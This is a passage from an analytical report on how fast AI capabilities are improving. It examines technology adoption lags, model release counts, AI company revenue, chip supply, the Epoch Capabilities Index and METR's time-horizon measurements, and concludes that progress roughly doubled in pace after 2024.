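|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 |
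| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across the whole set, the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 62 years. On that trend, nearly every major new technology that runs on existing networks should set a record. ChatGPT's quick arrival was therefore partly predictable from the trend.

How far generative AI beat the trend depends on the starting date. WIPO counts its "within days" from the release of ChatGPT, but Fink and colleagues count from invention, and they date the PC from 1973, eight years before the IBM PC. The comparable date for generative AI might be 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The fitted trend gives a lag of about nine years for a technology invented in 2017. ChatGPT took a little over five, so it beat the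 trend by a few years, a much smaller difference than that between days and decades.

For technologies invented after 1990, the lag appears to halve every 12 years. This would be a real acceleration, but it would have begun three decades before ChatGPT. The evidence is thin because it comes from three generations of mobile network, and the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The sample is also biased toward short lags. The data end in 2023, so a country that takes twenty years to adopt 4G can't yet appear in them, and Fink and colleagues chose technologies that were already widespread, so a recent invention could be included only if it had spread fast.

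A technology's arrival in a country is also a poor guide to how intensively it is used there. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that rich and poor countries' adoption lags had converged over two centuries, while their levels of use had diverged. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, although the latest mobile networks are an exception.

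The shrinking adoption lags reflect a kind of technical progress, since telegraphs, telephones, undersea cables and smartphones each made it easier for the next technology to spread. That progress had already happened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. ChatGPT's fast start is good evidence of how much infrastructure already existed, but we can infer little from it about how quickly researchers were improving AI models at the time.

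### Can adoption speed up later progress?

The best counterargument is that adoption can cause progress even if it doesn't measure it. Paying users fund computing power and researchers, and the prospect of more users attracts investors. Users' questions, corrections and complaints also show developers where a model fails, and some of them can be used to train the next one.

Jovanovic and Rousseau modelled Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, as the result of learning by doing, where computers get better and cheaper as people make more of them. In this model, computers improve faster when they spread faster. In a simple version, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20 and production to date doubles every year, cost falls by 20% a year. If production to date starts doubling every six months, cost falls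 by 36% a year.

In the same model, though, steady progress requires total production to keep doubling, and a product that gains the same number of users every year takes longer to double each time. Progress also increases adoption, because people buy more computers when computers get cheaper.

The link between adoption and technological progress is even weaker for AI. Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and answering their questions takes up chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for research. The extra money may also produce less progress than it used to. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in capabilities to about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with adoption having funded faster progress but equally consistent with other explanations, including the arrival of reasoning models.

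### AI as "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor are better known for a different claim, that rapid technical progress doesn't bring rapid change in society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods) and adoption, and hold that each has its own speed limit. Their term "normal" includes major technologies such as electricity and the internet.

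In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that individuals take time to learn what a tool is good for, but do so fairly predictably. Organisations and laws also have to change, and that may not happen at all. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't slowing it down, because earlier software had already made them efficient.

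Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. On this view, the quality of a new model is not evidence for or against slow change. In medicine, their main example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask whether testing could become faster too.

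Some people who expect faster change point out that workers are already using AI in fields such as medicine, where caution and regulation ought to have slowed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Those surveys predate today's much stronger models, so they are poor evidence of how doctors use AI in 2026.

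Another answer is that sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and associate it with the heads of AI companies who predict a century of progress in a few years. They object that it takes for granted that the bottlenecks will disappear. The history of reasoning models suggests that both sides are right about different barriers. OpenAI removed one obstacle with an automatic switch, but no software update can shorten a five-year follow-up of patients, at least until regulators accept another kind of evidence.

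The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts most weight on recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over improving AI. This may be the strongest answer because it largely avoids the problem of adoption. An AI company can use its own models in its research without first persuading hospitals, courts or airlines to change.

*Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the dispute, raises the possibility in its subtitle that advanced AI is impossible to develop "in an ivory tower". If so, developers need the experience that comes from wide use, and slow adoption would slow research too. Otherwise, adoption could stay flat even while the technology advanced faster than ever.

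Narayanan and Kapoor think that recursive self-improvement would still run into limits outside the technology, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. With Bommasani, they have started to test how close AI is to it. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

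## What do model releases, revenue and computing power say about the pace?

People often try to judge the pace of AI research more directly by looking at AI companies' model releases, revenue and purchases of computing power. The three indicators show different trends. OpenAI and Anthropic release models several times as often as they did in 2023. Their combined revenue grew faster each year until the summer of 2026 and then probably slowed. Growth in the supply of AI chips dropped sharply after 2023 and hasn't recovered.

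### Model releases

In September 2026 an animated chart of AI releases drew nearly a million views on X. It showed OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The article also counts 14 flagship models from the two companies between January and 22 September 2026 and at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers, which works out to about one every six days.

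A stricter count shows a smaller rise. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor versions and finds 24 major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic from the start of 2023 to June 2026. The chart on X had 42 by late September. Most of the difference must come from how the two counts define a major model, since the companies can't have released 18 more in those few months. Under SwiftAlerts' rule, Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled, to six, and OpenAI's more than doubled, to five.

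The time between OpenAI's main releases doesn't shrink steadily either. The table lists ChatGPT, the OpenAI models that SwiftAlerts gives as examples of major releases, and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.0 |
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | 4.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 7.1 |
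| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.4 |

Whole version numbers are an unreliable measure of pace because companies choose the names themselves. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and GPT-6 only 13 months after GPT-5, which would suggest a dramatic speed-up. But that count leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released as o1, outside the numbered series.

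Anthropic's average gap between model releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second, according to 新智元. Its Opus line kept about the same pace. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 came 60 days after that. The extra launches presumably came from other lines, such as Fable.

Release counts also don't show how much each model improves on the last. If a developer's models improve by 15 points a year on some index, it can release a model every six months that gains 7.5 points, or one every two months that gains 2.5. The second schedule has three times as many launches but the same yearly improvement.

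Many model releases do not advance the frontier. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. Within three weeks, xAI released Grok 4.7, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but none of them beat Astra's score. The record stood until 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

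Some of those September models mainly offered lower prices. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other. Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than its predecessor. Lower prices are also progress for customers, but a chart that counts launches gives a price cut the same weight as a new record.

Companies also time their releases for reasons unrelated to research. On 19 August, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the frontier seemed to have paused. The White House was then planning to vet new models before wide release. Two weeks later, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that developers were all iterating faster, but also that everyone had just come back from the summer holidays.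 IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes the business professor Ahmed Abbasi, who thinks developers are competing for customers' budgets and want to be seen innovating at least as fast as their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had another reason to appear active because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some finished models are never released, and others reach the public late. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The public went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 and didn't release a model of the same class to the general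 public until June, so a chart of public launches would date that advance two months late.

Still, some people draw large conclusions from how often companies release models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that if AI can improve itself even a little, the companies where this happens should ship faster and faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be doing so. SwiftAlerts plotted the releases to check, and the lines for those two companies did bend upward. Google's was flat through 2025 and then jumped in a single quarter, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had released nothing that counted since April 2025.

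Mollick was right about the pattern, but SwiftAlerts pointed out that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern. The numbers are also small. At five releases a year, one extra launch raises the rate by 20%.

### Revenue

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, since customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more out of it. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies accelerated even on a logarithmic scale, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. He left out Google, whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest.

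These numbers involve a lot of extrapolation. AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Annualising the growth in that figure adds a second extrapolation. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by 81. Todd didn't expect that pace to last, if only because there weren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

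Adding the companies' revenues together creates a subtler problem. Suppose one firm starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while a smaller one starts with 1 and grows tenfold each year.

| Year | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Total | Smaller firm's share | Growth of total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% | – |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 22% | 4.1-fold |
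| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 45% | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 428.8 | 1,000 | 1,428.8 | 70% | 6.4-fold |

Neither firm's growth rate rises, but the total's does, through a composition effect: the faster-growing firm accounts for a larger share of revenue each year. The total's growth rate is the average of the two firms' rates, weighted by their shares at the start of the year, so it rises towards tenfold but can't exceed it.

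Todd saw that this might explain much of his result. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic was catching up. He thought the test would come once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic might keep growing tenfold a year, which would mean the whole field had accelerated, or it might slow to OpenAI's rate.

*An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026, including $9 billion for Anthropic, and at $105 billion by August. Later figures come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) and *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The table compares these figures with what the two companies would have earned at constant growth rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold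 a year. It assumes that Anthropic's November figure describes the end of October.

| Run rate, $ billion | Start of 2026 | End of July, at constant rates | Summer, reported | October, at constant rates | Autumn, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 | 44 | over 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 34 | 65 | 61 | 81 |
| Total | 30 | 78 | 105 | 116 | 131 |

The composition effect therefore can't account for everything. Alone, it would have taken the total to about $78 billion by the end of July. The remaining $27 billion came from Anthropic, whose own growth sped up, while OpenAI stayed close to its old rate throughout.

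But Anthropic's fastest growth seems to have mostly ended by the summer. Its run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion in about three months, which is only 2.4-fold growth a year. If the later figure describes September, the annual rate is 3.7-fold, still far below tenfold. Growth was also uneven within those months, with a large jump in a single month, according to the company's November filing. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that growth might slow sharply.

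OpenAI's figures show how much such comparisons can depend on a single reported number. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was corrected to $50 billion, a change larger than OpenAI's run rate in August 2025, which was $13 billion. The correction lowered OpenAI's growth rate since January from about fivefold a year, a clear acceleration, to about threefold, its usual rate.

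Revenue may accelerate even when capability does not. You and Bye think the 2026 surge came from coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, which became good enough for serious work around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern earlier. GPT-3 brought in at most tens of millions of dollars a year, ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

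A slight gain in reliability may take an agent from earning almost nothing, because it makes too many mistakes to be trusted, to earning billions. Steady improvement can therefore produce a sudden burst of revenue when agents cross such a threshold, followed by slower growth as the remaining customers start using them. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, but they can't tell how many more thresholds lie ahead.

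Revenue can also understate progress. When a developer halves its price, customers must use twice as much to keep revenue the same. Todd thinks prices are more likely to be below the value of AI than above it, because freely available models keep competition strong.

### Computing power

Developers need computing power both to train models and to run them, so its growth should give some indication of how fast capability is growing. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, added up the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter. The quarterly total grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its doubling time went from under five months to nine.

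There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. But Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second.

An older estimate from Epoch AI looks more favourable, with total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two estimates are compatible because the older one includes the 2023 boom and counts all existing chips, while the newer one counts only each quarter's additions. When growth in additions slows, growth in the total slows too, but later.

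The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computing has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The leading companies can therefore have plenty of new computing power even while worldwide growth slows.

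It is harder to say how much of this computing power goes into training any one model. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The highest known figures suggest that growth has slowed lately. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 500 septillion calculations (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros), and GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion fourteen months later. The record less than doubled in that time, while the earlier trend would have raised it more than sixfold. But the research publisher Our World in Data, which presents Epoch's data, notes that about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger training run could easily be missing. Mythos Preview, for example, cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd took as a hint that it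 was about five times as large.

### How an input can slow while capability speeds up

On 11 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported the slower growth in chips and Fable 5.2's record score in the same newsletter. The score was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The two findings are compatible because a developer with 2.5 times as many new chips as the year before still has far more computing power.

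Developers also learn to do more with each chip. A rough way to combine the two is to multiply them:

growth in effective computing power = growth in physical computing power × growth in efficiency

If physical computing power grows sixfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective computing power grows 18-fold. If physical growth then drops to 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow 7.2-fold a year to maintain that pace, and faster still to exceed it. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data cut the computing power needed to develop a model of given quality to about a third each year. At that rate, effective computing power would grow only 7.5-fold, or 12-fold for a company whose own computing power grows fourfold. Better efficiency could offset part of the slowdown, but it would have to improve much faster than it used to in order to offset all of it.

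The hardware may have improved more than the usual measure suggests. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power, the number of calculations chips can perform, grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better suited to running agents, so they do more of that work with the same nominal computing power.

Companies can also move chips from one use to another. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Developers at first used little computing power for this training, so they could increase the amount very quickly without buying many more chips. In early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep expanding it at that rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their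 infrastructure.

Chips sold in one year train models that come out the next, so the faster progress Epoch AI dates to April 2024 could partly result from the 2023 boom. If so, the slower growth since then should eventually slow progress in capability, unless something else makes up for it.

### The price of computing power

When supply can't keep up with demand, prices rise. Todd reports that the price of computing power had been falling by around 30% a year as chips improved, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Had the old trend continued, the price would have fallen by about 11% over those months, so it ended up about 46% above trend.

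Todd sees this as a possible early sign of an AI takeoff. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour, and by his estimate it could do the work of about ten GPT-5-level workers. If AI could fully replace an office worker, companies should be willing to pay much more, perhaps $50 an hour. So a rising price could reflect better AI, but it could equally reflect more customers, or customers who run agents for hours instead of asking a single question. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

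AI of a given quality can get cheaper even when chip prices rise. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. A 30% rise in chip prices is small compared with those declines.

The shortage may ease in 2027. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that data-centre construction will accelerate, adding more than 50 gigawatts of capacity that year. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed about 25, but the three analysts have already identified over 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 sites. They add that the shortage could then move from buildings to chips, in which case computing power might not grow by a record amount even if construction does.

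## How are AI models of different years put on one scale?

Releases, revenue and chip sales are only indirect evidence of how fast AI improves. Measuring capability directly means comparing models released years apart, and no single benchmark stays useful long enough for that. The two main alternatives are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take people. The two scales agree fairly well for models up to 2025. In early 2026, though, the best models could do almost every task in METR's collection, and estimates of their time horizons became very uncertain.

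### Why a single benchmark isn't enough

A benchmark can't distinguish between two models if its questions are too hard or too easy for both. GPT-2 (2019) was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. These examples come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI.

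A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum. Researchers then write a harder one, often choosing questions that current models get wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered its questions against the best models of the time. Scores on such a benchmark start near zero by design and aren't comparable with scores on the old one. If one model gains 5 points on an old test, from 90% to 95%, and its successor gains 20 points on a new test, from 2% to 22%, we can't tell from those scores alone which step was bigger.

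### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues give every benchmark a difficulty and every model a capability, both on the same scale. They predict each score from the gap between the two:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m,b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get better.
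- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that level, and shallower if the questions vary more in difficulty. Exam boards use similar equations, known as item response theory, to compare candidates who took different tests.

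A small invented example shows how the fitting works. Two models take the same two tests.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 12% |
| Newer model | 95% | 88% |

The calculation needs a starting point, so the easy test gets a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undoes σ. On the easy test, it is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, for the older model, so that model's capability is 1. For the newer model it is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 3, so its capability is 3. On the hard test, the log odds are about −2 for the older model and 2 for the newer one. They rise by 4 while capability rises by only 2, so the hard test has a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2, halfway between the two, would score 50% on the hard test, so the test's difficulty is 2.

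Models that have no test in common can now be compared. Suppose a third model took only the easy test and scored 50%, which gives it a capability of 0. A fourth took only the hard test and scored 98%. The log odds of 98% are about 4, so 2 × (C − 2) = 4 and the fourth model's capability is 4, four units ahead of the third. This comparison is possible because the first two models took both tests.

The 2025 paper did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fits every score exactly, so a computer searches for the set that fits best overall. The scores vary in quality because Epoch AI ran some of the tests under consistent conditions but took other results from outside sources, which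 often test different models in different ways. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are especially uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them.

Frontier capability rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that capability rises over time or that any rise is linear.

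### Why the unit and the zero point are arbitrary

Doubling every capability and difficulty in the example above and halving both slopes leaves every predicted score the same. So does adding 100 to every capability and difficulty. The data therefore can't determine the unit or the zero point, and someone has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, 0.55 units is roughly 15 points.

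This means that only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a model with a score of 150 isn't "15% better" than one with 130. One way to interpret a gap is to compare it with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is above GPT-4 by about half that gap.

The scale's arbitrary unit doesn't prevent us from measuring acceleration, because a pace that doubles on one version of the scale doubles on all of them. The assumption of an S-shaped curve matters more, because a different curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another, which might bend a straight trend.

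Using one number per model also hides what each model is good at. The formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI has since calculated separate scores by subject. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software, by 164 to 167. (Epoch AI has also published an overall score of 169 for Astra, presumably because it refits the index as new results come in.)

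### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon uses much the same mathematics, but the difficulty of a task comes from how long it takes a person. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. These are some of them:

| Task | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
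| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite a tool for testing trades, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR first times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions as the AI. The 2025 paper used more than 800 such attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.

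Each model then attempts each task several times (six, in METR's current procedure), and a program marks the results. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much the log odds fall each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

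Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. A 12-minute task is a fifth as long, or about 2.3 halvings, which raises the log odds of success from 0 to 1.4. That is an 80% chance, so the model's 80% horizon is 12 minutes. A five-hour task lowers the log odds to −1.4, a 20% chance. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

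A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

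### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested the second assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. It held for most task lengths, but the difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and some of that growth was probably easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart.

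The human times are also approximate. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The times also depend heavily on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results with these uncertainties included. METR ignores attempts in which a person gave up or failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without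 changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data from METR.

### Converting one scale into the other

The ECI covers many more subjects, but its unit has no meaning outside the index, while a time horizon is easy to interpret but is mostly about software. Ho and colleagues linked the two. They took the models with both kinds of score, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result, in minutes, was

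horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table compares this formula with METR's estimates from its original tasks and from the larger set it introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from formula (minutes) | METR, original tasks | METR, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

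The formula is off by up to about a third on the original tasks, a small error given that the horizons range from a few minutes to a few hours. According to the paper, capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

The formula also converts the yearly pace of capability growth into growth in time horizons, and a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in those horizons. If capability rises by 0.55 units in a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, because the 4.58 cancels out. The doubling time is then 12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55), or about 4 months. The paper's main text gives around five months, but a footnote gives this calculation. The confidence interval for the yearly pace implies a doubling time of 3.4 to 5 months. METR's own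 figure for models since 2023, 131 days, falls inside that range.

### What happens at the top of the scale

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. By 2026 it was running out of them. The larger set contains 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12.

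The next model, Opus 4.6, was much harder to place. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the benchmark was nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the figure literally, but thought it showed that her January forecast of about 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

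Because direct measurements are unreliable above that point, some people have estimated newer models' horizons from their ECI scores. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam concluded that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

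METR had warned that its tasks are tidier than most real work, so the gap doesn't show that it measured them wrongly. If the gap stayed constant, the pace would be the same on both, although Naam thinks the gap is widening. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that it might stay constant. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, so this result may be weak evidence about work that only a person can judge.

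METR addressed both problems in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others with no simple right answer. On the longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

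Long tasks take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a 40-hour task would require about 160 hours. Sixteen such tasks would take about as long as all the timed attempts in the 2025 paper combined.

The open-ended tasks test the judgement that AI research requires. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests for AI, which METR's researchers rated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of these tests useful. The best models are still improving at this. Opus 5.5 and similar models reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar".

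Ratings like these make it harder to measure the pace of progress. They have no unit, so they can't give a doubling time, and each one takes an expert's time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain difficult to establish.

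## Have AI capabilities improved faster since 2024?

On the best available measures, AI capabilities have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all show the change. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and programming, and some of the apparent speed-up may come from changes in the tests.

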